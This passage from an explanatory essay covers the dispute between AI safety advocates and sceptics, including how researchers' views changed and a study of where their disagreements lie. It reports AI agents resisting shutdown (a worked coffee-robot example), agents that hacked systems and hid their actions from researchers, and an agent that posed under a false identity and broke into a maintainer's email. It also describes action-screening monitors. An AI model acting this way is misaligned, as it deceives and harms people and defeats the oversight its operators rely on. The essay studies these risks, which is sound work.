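Gates and Collin Burns then tested introductions to the subject on 28 randomly selected authors from machine learning conferences, who rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. A series of essays by Jacob Steinhardt, who had co-written the 2016 list of problems, came first. Gates's talk and a piece by Sam Bowman followed, ahead of pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. The researchers tended to dislike the last two, by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, although safety advocates thought highly of both. In their comments, the researchers asked for more material from AI researchers, more empirical evidence, and less about philosophy and extinction.

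Some safety advocates noticed a problem with this ranking. Steinhardt barely mentions alignment in his essays and makes no explicit claim about extinction, so an article on a different subject might have won. Gates and Burns had measured what researchers enjoyed and agreed with, which is easier to achieve than a change of mind. But Gates's talk deals with extinction at length and still did well, so the researchers were apparently willing to hear about it from someone who engaged with their objections. (They also knew that Gates was running the study.)

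The results started an argument among advocates about honesty. One suggested starting with points that researchers already accept and giving them a few months to think about the implications. Another was frightened by the idea of choosing arguments because they are convincing rather than because they are true. Starting with the easy part is ordinary teaching and doesn't make the later parts false. But a researcher who agrees to talk about robust software may feel tricked after learning that the speaker had extinction in mind.

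Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, had somewhere between 100 and 200 conversations with academics about AI safety while he was a doctoral student in Tübingen. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), he reported that people took him less seriously when he began with extinction and were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of seeing what happens inside a neural network. He understood this reaction because he tends to be sceptical himself when someone claims that overusing fertiliser will end civilisation, since he can't think of a detailed mechanism.

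He also stopped trying to convert people and began explaining why some researchers were worried, because people who are pressured can feel as if a Jehovah's Witness were bothering them. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, similarly likened academics' old suspicion of the subject to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

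### Scepticism as denial

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, signed the 2015 letter but later took a much harsher line. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he classified the sceptics, looked for the causes of their doubts and suggested ways to reduce them. He borrowed his definitions from writing on climate change denial, and warned that "AI risk denialism" could do similar damage by delaying safeguards. He called sceptics smart, ethical and "otherwise wonderful people". He also accepted that "skepticism" was a reasonable word for doubts about superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker than for climate change and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist.

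Yampolskiy listed 35 kinds of objection and answered most of them in a few sentences. Some of the answers are good, such as his reply that people who say they can always turn an AI off can't even turn off a computer virus, which is far less capable. His weaker answers include the argument that even the tiniest probability of superintelligence, multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, outweighs the sceptics' case. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinite, so the same reasoning would justify unlimited spending to prevent any imaginable catastrophe. Hobbhahn found that academics suspected him of using this trick.

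The comparison with climate science has a similar weakness. Yampolskiy defines denial as unwarranted doubt about a scientific consensus, and says that a broad consensus exists within the AI safety community and beyond it. Yet he writes in his conclusion that the field began outside academia because most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical. Climate scientists agree about warming after measuring it, whereas many people who work on AI safety entered the field because they already believed in the danger. Yampolskiy also says, correctly, that facts aren't subject to a vote, but that means a consensus among safety researchers can't settle the matter either.

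His explanations of scepticism include ignorance of the literature, a financial interest in AI, and expertise in the wrong subject. He points out that an expert on cement doesn't necessarily know where to put a building's emergency exits. That is a fair warning to a computer vision specialist who has never read about alignment. But he also dismisses people without formal training, so on his account safety researchers are almost the only competent judges of whether their own field matters. This has consequences outside the field because, as *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) explains, a discipline's boundaries affect which researchers count as experts and get a place in political discussions.

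Yampolskiy quotes LeCun as arguing that evolution gave people the desire to control resources and influence others, and that engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. LeCun said they would have to be "extremely talented" and also "extremely stupid and careless" to produce a robot that destroyed everything in its path to fetch a coffee. Yampolskiy answers that some research suggests such drives appear for economic and game-theoretic reasons, whether or not anyone builds them in. LeCun could dispute that research, and one of them might learn something. But if an advocate replies that LeCun has a financial interest in AI, that gives him no technical claim to answer, and any further objection may only seem to confirm that he is biased.

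Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, suggested ways to counter misinformation about superintelligence, including "reputation costs". Yampolskiy thought they would also work against scepticism. But sceptics, unlike people spreading misinformation, may be right. Junior academics already risk ridicule if they raise the subject, and with reputation costs they would also risk it if they expressed doubts. The safest course would be to say nothing, and advocates would lose the people most able to find flaws in their arguments.

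Yampolskiy mainly proposes educating sceptics. He thinks it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best literature and remain unconvinced. A 2009 panel of AI researchers, chaired by Horvitz and Bart Selman, had also recommended education, but with the opposite message. The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and wanted people outside the field to be told how unlikely such radical outcomes were. Gates's interviews suggest that talking to researchers changes some minds, but that many people hear the arguments and still disagree.

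Yampolskiy also accepts in the paper that healthy scepticism keeps researchers honest and that it improved early AI research. He discloses that he would benefit if AI safety flourished, and suggests that scientists from other fields judge the evidence on particular claims. The advice he quotes on talking to general audiences resembles Hobbhahn's, and includes avoiding overly vivid descriptions of disasters and, in most cases, science fiction.

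### Doomers, cultists and cigarette makers

Yampolskiy had been provoked, and he opens his paper with a long list of insults, including "AI weenies", "fearmongers", "pseudoscientific" and "mental masturbation". Many come from Maciej Cegłowski's talk to web developers, and others from a technology think tank that had given "alarmists" its Luddite Award. An advocate who calls a machine learning researcher a denier may therefore be retaliating for something that researcher never said.

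"Doomer" has much the same effect on advocates as "denier" has on sceptics. Strictly, it means someone who expects disaster, but people also use it for anyone who talks about the possibility. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance, the usual median in surveys of the field, expects humanity to survive but can still be called a doomer. "Cult" is worse, because it implies that the believers can't think for themselves. Someone with a specific point about reward hacking then has to show that they are rational before others will discuss the argument.

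Labels such as "cultist" and "denier" sometimes contain a fair observation. Ahmed and colleagues saw a risk that the close-knit safety community would come to think alike, and Transformer reports that many safety researchers share funders, offices, homes and partners. (Transformer's own main funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is at the centre of that network.) Industry sceptics also have conflicts of interest, as Yampolskiy says. Critics can raise and check either point without using the labels.

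Both sides of the superintelligence debate compare their opponents with tobacco companies. Yampolskiy likens sceptics in the AI industry to the tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, starts with the tobacco companies whose executives met in 1953 and decided to ask for more research instead of accepting the findings against them. He thinks AI companies have found a different way to avoid regulation, by flooding the debate with warnings about possible future risks.

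### What the new language gained and lost

AI safety has become respectable in universities. David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe", while Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program rose about twentyfold in three years. Advocates can't take all the credit, because AI also improved enormously over the same period. Hobbhahn, who noticed the change even before ChatGPT, thought advocates had become better at explaining the risk and could point to respected academics who took it seriously. He also thought AI had become good enough for people to picture the danger.

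Some of the gain also comes only from relabeling existing work. Hobbhahn found that many academics preferred to redescribe their current topic as safety research instead of changing what they did, and he admitted doing this himself. If a department has ten safety projects and 20 others add the word "safety" to their grant applications without changing an experiment, the count triples but the amount of safety research stays the same. Even people who agreed with Hobbhahn that the problem was very serious rarely changed their work.

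The words have also shifted in meaning. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a long-standing member of the safety community recalls a researcher saying, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". The author thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. Companies have also found uses for the vagueness. De et al. (2026) analysed how companies talk about safety and call it "a strategic discourse shaped by actors with the resources" to influence the public and regulators. Because "safety" can mean preventing extinction or stopping a chatbot from swearing, a company can truthfully say that it invests in safety without specifying which it means.

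Other researchers complain that advocates have tied safety too closely to extinction. Researchers from Edinburgh and Carnegie Mellon argued in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025 that the emphasis on existential risk may exclude people who are committed to AI safety but approach it differently, according to the abstract reproduced by Longterm Wiki. Someone who has spent years making medical software reliable may reasonably resent needing an opinion about superintelligence to belong to the field. Both complaints can be justified, because a broad definition attracts more researchers and a narrow one makes it clearer what they are supposed to prevent.

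Advocates have also neglected some simple ways to reach researchers. Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. Many post on LessWrong, an online forum where discussion is fast but most academics never look. Researchers who work on language complain that newcomers from the safety community rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences. Hobbhahn agreed that his community sometimes repeated existing work, and academics had pointed him to useful research on robustness that he hadn't known about.

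Since 2025, some advocates have returned to blunt language, often to reach the public rather than researchers. For about a decade, donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Now advocates also pay for online videos. The videos on the campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. The public will listen without seeing evidence like the boat experiment, but is also less able than researchers to spot a bad argument.

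The Future of Life Institute avoided the word "superintelligence" in its 2015 letter but put it in the title of a September 2025 statement. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely. The advocates would therefore still need researchers to agree.

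## Who changed their minds, and who did not?

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, all signed the Future of Life Institute's letter on robust AI in January 2015, when none of them was warning of extinction. By October 2026, as Forlini noted, LeCun was the only one of the three not deeply concerned about the risks of AI. All three helped invent the technology, so ignorance of it can't explain their disagreement.

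### Bengio and the speed of progress

In 2015, Bengio was calm largely because he thought superintelligence was far off. Erik Sofge, who interviewed him for Popular Science, wrote that time was the common thread in the researchers' answers, and that Bengio had not ruled out "the future unknown". One answer was that researchers would be baffled if they could soon build a machine as intelligent as a mouse. Someone who is unworried because superintelligence seems far off ought to reconsider if machines improve much faster than expected.

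Bengio changed his mind. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he recalled that ChatGPT made him realise that "things were moving a lot faster" than he and his colleagues had anticipated. The programs he was playing with would have sounded like science fiction a few years earlier. In 2023 he signed both the pause letter and the statement on extinction. He has also said that researchers want to feel good about their work, and that this had made it easy for him to set aside the arguments about risk. His explanation is plausible, but it counts against LeCun only if LeCun's own arguments fail.

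In July 2024 Bengio published an essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, which works through the objections:

- To people who think AGI is far away, he replies that nobody can be sure of this, and that laws, treaties and safety research take years to prepare.
- To people who trust companies to build well-behaved machines, he replies that nobody yet knows how to guarantee good behaviour, and that competition rewards speed.
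- To people who make the distraction argument, he replies that society can work on present and future harms together.
- To people who compare the worry to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about God's existence, he replies that the probabilities here are not tiny. The median in the AI Impacts surveys was 5%.

The last reply is much better than Roman Yampolskiy's multiplying by infinity, because it uses finite numbers. A reader can accept Bengio's case without thinking that catastrophe is likely. But uncertainty justifies only some preparation, and the essay can't establish how much progress people should give up for it.

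Bengio's outlook has kept changing since then. In October 2025 he warned that humanity risked extinction within ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). Three months later Fortune (2026) reported that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his latest research pointed to a technical solution.

He calls the solution Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own. People could use it for research and to monitor AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action causes serious harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. If the limit were one in a million and an agent proposed deleting a hospital's backup files, the monitor would need a good estimate of the consequences but would not need to know the agent's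 goals. Critics doubt that the design would work this well in practice, and fear that it will arrive too late because frontier models are improving quickly and are expensive to match.

In November 2026 Bengio sounded pessimistic again, judging by the title of CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. This is consistent with what he said in January, because he can believe both that the problem has a solution and that the companies won't wait for it.

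### Hinton's second thoughts

When people asked Hinton why he worked on AI, he used to borrow a line from J. Robert Oppenheimer about going ahead with anything "technically sweet". He no longer does, and to some extent he regrets his life's work, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, an interview for El País (Alpañés, 2026). In November 2026, he told an audience in Toronto that he and his peers had always assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people, according to *'Sock puppets'*, a Forbes Australia report on the lecture (Field, 2026).

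When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He had also come to suspect that digital networks learn in a better way than brains do. He told MIT Technology Review that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. If a network stores more knowledge in a hundredth of the connections, its training method may be better than the brain's.

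Hinton's comparison of how much GPT-4 and people know is suggestive, but it favours the machine. GPT-4 was trained on far more text than anyone can read in a lifetime, and people use a large part of their brains for seeing and moving, which a count of facts doesn't measure. His other point, that copies of a digital network can pool what they learn, is sounder, although Michael I. Jordan doubts the conclusions Hinton draws from it.

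His estimates of the danger vary widely. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was reasonable. In October, the headline of the El País interview quoted him as saying he was "not a doomer" and saw a 1% chance that AI "will destroy us". In November, Kennedy (2026) asked him in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* whether AI might really exterminate mankind, and he answered that there was "a significant chance of that". He may have had different events or dates in mind each time, but more likely he has no precise figure to give, and nobody should treat either percentage as a measurement. Even 1% is large for a risk of this size, since 1% of the world's population is more than 80 million people.

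Hinton's practical proposals have been steadier. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he asks for independent evaluators to test models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration makes companies show that medicines are safe. He compares regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he joined 400 scientists in October in calling for a global body to contain AI. Kennedy places him firmly among those who would slow development down. He also told her that too little effort goes into working out how people could share the planet with a superintelligence.

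*AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* (Booth, 2026) reports Hinton's warning that AI could cause a major incident by the end of 2027, perhaps by knocking out banks or electricity supplies for a time. He has been wrong about dates before. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but radiologists are still at work. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's record of predictions in the autumn of 2026. Hinton replied in the same week that the letter he signed appeared.

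### LeCun on intelligence and the drive to dominate

LeCun called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023, according to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023). Forlini's headline includes the words "zero concerns", which LeCun used in the interview about recent incidents with rogue AI agents. He expressed a similar lack of concern about extinction, saying he wasn't worried "at all".

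One of his two reasons concerns the technology. In January 2026 he said that large language models would never reach humanlike intelligence and that researchers needed a completely different approach, as Fortune (2026) reported from Davos. The year's results in mathematics are some evidence against this claim, and in Seoul in October he made an exception for mathematics and software. He also said there that AI advances gradually and in many fields at once, so a machine with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and take over (Park reports the remarks).

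LeCun's other reason would still apply even if language models became superintelligent. He was already distinguishing intelligence from autonomy in 2015, in the same article as Bengio's remarks on the distant future. In a 2019 essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Evolution gave such drives to animals that compete for rank in a group. LeCun points out that orangutans are clever but live mostly alone and have little interest in ruling one another. He therefore expects intelligent machines not to want power unless someone builds that desire into them.

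Progress in AI changed Bengio's mind but not LeCun's because they had different reasons for not worrying. Bengio had thought dangerous AI was far away, and progress brought it closer. LeCun thinks superintelligent AI won't be dangerous if engineers design it properly, and its arriving sooner is no evidence against that.

He has also proposed a design, which he calls objective-driven AI. It chooses its actions in four steps:

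1. A model of the world predicts what would follow from each course of action.
2. A fixed scoring module, which the designers write and the system can't change, marks each predicted outcome. It rewards finishing the task and penalises breaking safety rules.
3. The system searches for the course of action with the best score.
4. Only then does it act.

A language model produces text one piece at a time, and training can only make bad text less likely. LeCun thinks hard-wired rules would be much more dependable. His design, like Bengio's, would have a separate component examine an action before the system takes it.

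### You can't deliver coffee when you're switched off

The standard reply is that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on, even if it has no drive for power or survival. Suppose a robot earns one point for each cup of coffee it delivers. It could deliver 100 cups in its working life, but its owner plans to switch it off after ten. The robot could accept this, disable the switch, which would take as long as two deliveries, or talk the owner out of the plan, which would take as long as five.

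| What the robot does | Points | Points with a 200-point penalty for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Disables the switch | 98 | −102 |
| Persuades the owner | 95 | 95 |

In the middle column, the robot disables the switch even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. LeCun would add a rule, as in the right-hand column, that makes disabling the switch the worst choice. The robot then persuades the owner not to use the switch, because the designers did not think of persuasion as tampering. They can add another rule for that, but safety advocates worry that a very capable system will keep finding options that nobody listed.

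Another repair is to give the robot, when its owner switches it off, exactly the points it would have earned by carrying on. After ten cups that is 90 points, so the robot gets 100 either way and has no reason to resist. Researchers at MIRI and Oxford described the faults in this idea in 2015. If the robot gets slightly too many points for being switched off, it gains by provoking its owner into doing so. A robot that gets the same score either way also has no reason to keep the switch working.

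LeCun can reply that the example depends on an open-ended goal, since a robot that has to deliver one cup and then stop gains very little by fighting its owner. This reply works well for the coffee robot but less well for an agent that works on a company's behalf for weeks, which is closer to what the industry wants to sell. He can also say that engineers will discover the missing rules by testing weaker machines first. His case therefore depends on progress being gradual and on failures appearing while they are still small.

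In his version of the reply, Bengio told the World Economic Forum in an interview that people who build AI will want to shut it down and replace it with something better, and that an AI that understood this might try to escape. If it had copied itself onto many computers, unplugging one of them would not shut it down. Bengio said that systems are already beginning to understand they face replacement: "We already see that happening."

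Hinton gives up the crudest form of the argument, in which a superintelligent AI follows an instruction without understanding its purpose. He says a moderately intelligent AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere might decide to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted the reduction so they could live in a better world. He still worries that such a system might take control simply to get things done because, as he argued in Toronto, it could understand what people want without wanting it too.

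LeCun and Hinton have both commented on the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun told Forlini. He blamed leaky and badly designed "sandboxes", the closed environments in which developers test agents, and called such incidents totally preventable. Hinton agrees that the agents were told to exploit a software flaw, but stresses that they worked together and hid what they were doing from the researchers. LeCun's description is less reassuring than he intends, because advocates have never claimed that a machine must disobey to be dangerous. An agent that does harm while doing what its developers asked is close to the example they have used for years.

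Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on people's ratings, described a similar case at Hinton's lecture. During a safety evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the project's maintainer stood in its way, the agent created a second identity, posing as an ordinary user, to argue that the code was fine, and broke into the maintainer's email. The agent was trying to complete a task, and nothing in Christiano's account suggests a desire to rule anybody. But this single episode doesn't show that a stronger system would defeat a well-built sandbox.

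The men also disagree about fine-tuning, the usual remedy. LeCun said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models to stop them giving dangerous answers. Hinton and Christiano called training on people's ratings a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it teaches a system to get high ratings, not necessarily to help.

LeCun thinks the talk itself does harm. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he says that a small proportion of high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. Unlike the critics who see the warnings as a sales pitch, he considers them the worst marketing imaginable. He also called Dario Amodei "deluded" and effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that funds much safety work, "super toxic". Those are judgements about people and do not address the coffee robot argument. LeCun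 also has a commercial interest, since his company, AMI Labs, is working on an alternative to the language models that Amodei sells.

### The Munk Debate

In June 2023, LeCun and Bengio took opposite sides at the Munk Debate in Toronto, on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio argued for the motion with Max Tegmark, who had circulated the 2015 letter. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. Mitchell had long argued that a machine without the common sense to see what people meant would not deserve to be called superintelligent, a point Hinton now concedes with his carbon dioxide example.

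About two thirds of the audience supported the motion before the debate, and slightly fewer did afterwards. The organisers award victory to the side that gains votes, so LeCun and Mitchell won, although most of the audience still disagreed with them. Either side can cite the result, but it is weak evidence, because a net shift of a few percentage points may hide larger movements in both directions. If 13% of the audience had turned against the motion and 10% had switched to supporting it, the net change would have been only three points. The voters had also bought tickets to a debate, and probably few of them were AI researchers.

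### Changes of date and changes of mind

Many other people have revised their opinions, usually about when superintelligence might come. A Defense One headline from November 2026 includes the words "I was seriously wrong" and the claim that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). The article is about how AI is speeding up research and may create a runaway loop. An expert who moves a forecast from 2045 to 2027 has admitted a large error about speed, but may have worried about the danger all along or may still think that a superintelligence would be harmless.

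The same caution applies to people who have moved the other way. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, later postponed his predicted dates. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, told the paper that many others had done the same "as they realise how jagged AI performance is", meaning that a system can do one task very well and a similar one very badly. Kokotajlo is still pessimistic about the outcome, however. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that current AI was "nowhere near" human-level AGI, but he had also signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

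It is much harder to find a prominent researcher who once feared extinction and then stopped. Bengio comes closest, but he became more optimistic in January because of a possible solution, not because he had stopped believing in the danger. This imbalance is mild evidence for the advocates. It would be stronger if researchers who stop worrying were as likely to say so publicly as those who start. Some eminent sceptics have also kept their views, including Jordan, as his interview with Cerf made clear.

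### Facts, forecasts or values?

If the sceptics and the advocates want different things, more evidence won't bring them together. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find out by taking apart what guests had said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running series of interviews that often last two or three hours. They used 491 episodes, from 2018 to March 2026, and had language models do most of the work:

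1. The models summarised each guest's views on the risks of AI.
2. They split each argument into a conclusion and its premises. A premise could be a fact about the present or past, a forecast, a claim about causes, a value judgement or a definition. The models also filled in premises that the speaker had left unsaid.
3. They paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. In 7,526 of these, nobody could consistently hold both conclusions.
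4. They looked for the premises that clashed, and set aside any clash that would disappear once another was settled. What remained were the root disagreements.

Guests argue about facts more than anything else, so one might expect facts to cause most of the trouble. Koçak and colleagues therefore compared each kind of premise's share of the arguments with its share of the root disagreements about existential risk:

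| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts about the present or past | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Two thirds of the root disagreements are about what will happen or what causes what, about a ninth are about values, and the rest are about definitions. Values and definitions accounted for a larger share when guests talked about AI companions, so the method doesn't produce the same result for every subject.

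Koçak and colleagues use LeCun and Yampolskiy as their example. LeCun argued on a podcast that people will have AI assistants that block manipulation by hostile AI, as spam filters block junk mail, and that countermeasures have always followed new technology. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said it would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs for a hundred years or more, with no second chance. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could help the world recover from a disaster, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that nobody survives.

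The study also counted the causal stories on each side. The pessimists' most common story, in 14 arguments, was a misaligned superintelligence whose goals have no place for people. Among optimists, ten arguments relied on there being no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, and six on LeCun's point that people design AI, so it lacks the drives that evolution produces. If podcast guests are representative, more sceptics resemble Bengio in 2015 than LeCun in 2026, and further progress could change their minds.

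These numbers warrant caution, partly because podcast guests tend to be famous and talkative. Two reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 arguments that the models had extracted, but that check did not cover the later sorting of disagreements. One of the three models came from Anthropic and another from OpenAI, and leaders of both companies are parties to the dispute.

The study may also undercount disagreements about values. Podcast guests all agree that extinction would be bad, but two people who both put the risk at 1% can still disagree about whether curing diseases is worth that risk. Such disagreements may matter more in a parliament than in an interview.

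### What would count as evidence

Evidence can in principle settle forecasts and causal claims, and each of the three prizewinners has given some idea of what would matter to him. LeCun wrote in 2024 that before anyone urgently works out how to control machines much smarter than people, there should be "the beginning of a hint of a design" for one smarter than a house cat. He said in Seoul that AI still needs to understand the physical world and predict what to do next, as people can. His company, AMI Labs, is trying to build AI that can do this, and if it succeeds, the time to discuss control may have come by his own standard.

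Hinton said in September that people might be safer with a more intelligent AI if its main concern were their well-being, whereas at present its main concern is to achieve whatever goal it has. He knows of few cases in nature where a less intelligent creature controls a more intelligent one, and his usual example is a baby and its mother. Bengio would see a working Scientist AI as good news. None of these is a precise test, because a sceptic and an advocate could watch the same machine behave kindly for a year and still disagree about whether it was kind or only biding its time.

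In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were not, and had them argue for weeks. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, the sceptics put it at about 0.1%, and the debate barely brought their estimates closer. Both groups said their estimates would shift depending on whether METR or a similar evaluator found before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if this happened, and the worried group would worry somewhat less if it didn't. But neither group expected to change its estimate enough to reach agreement, largely because the sceptics thought any serious danger lay much further in the future.
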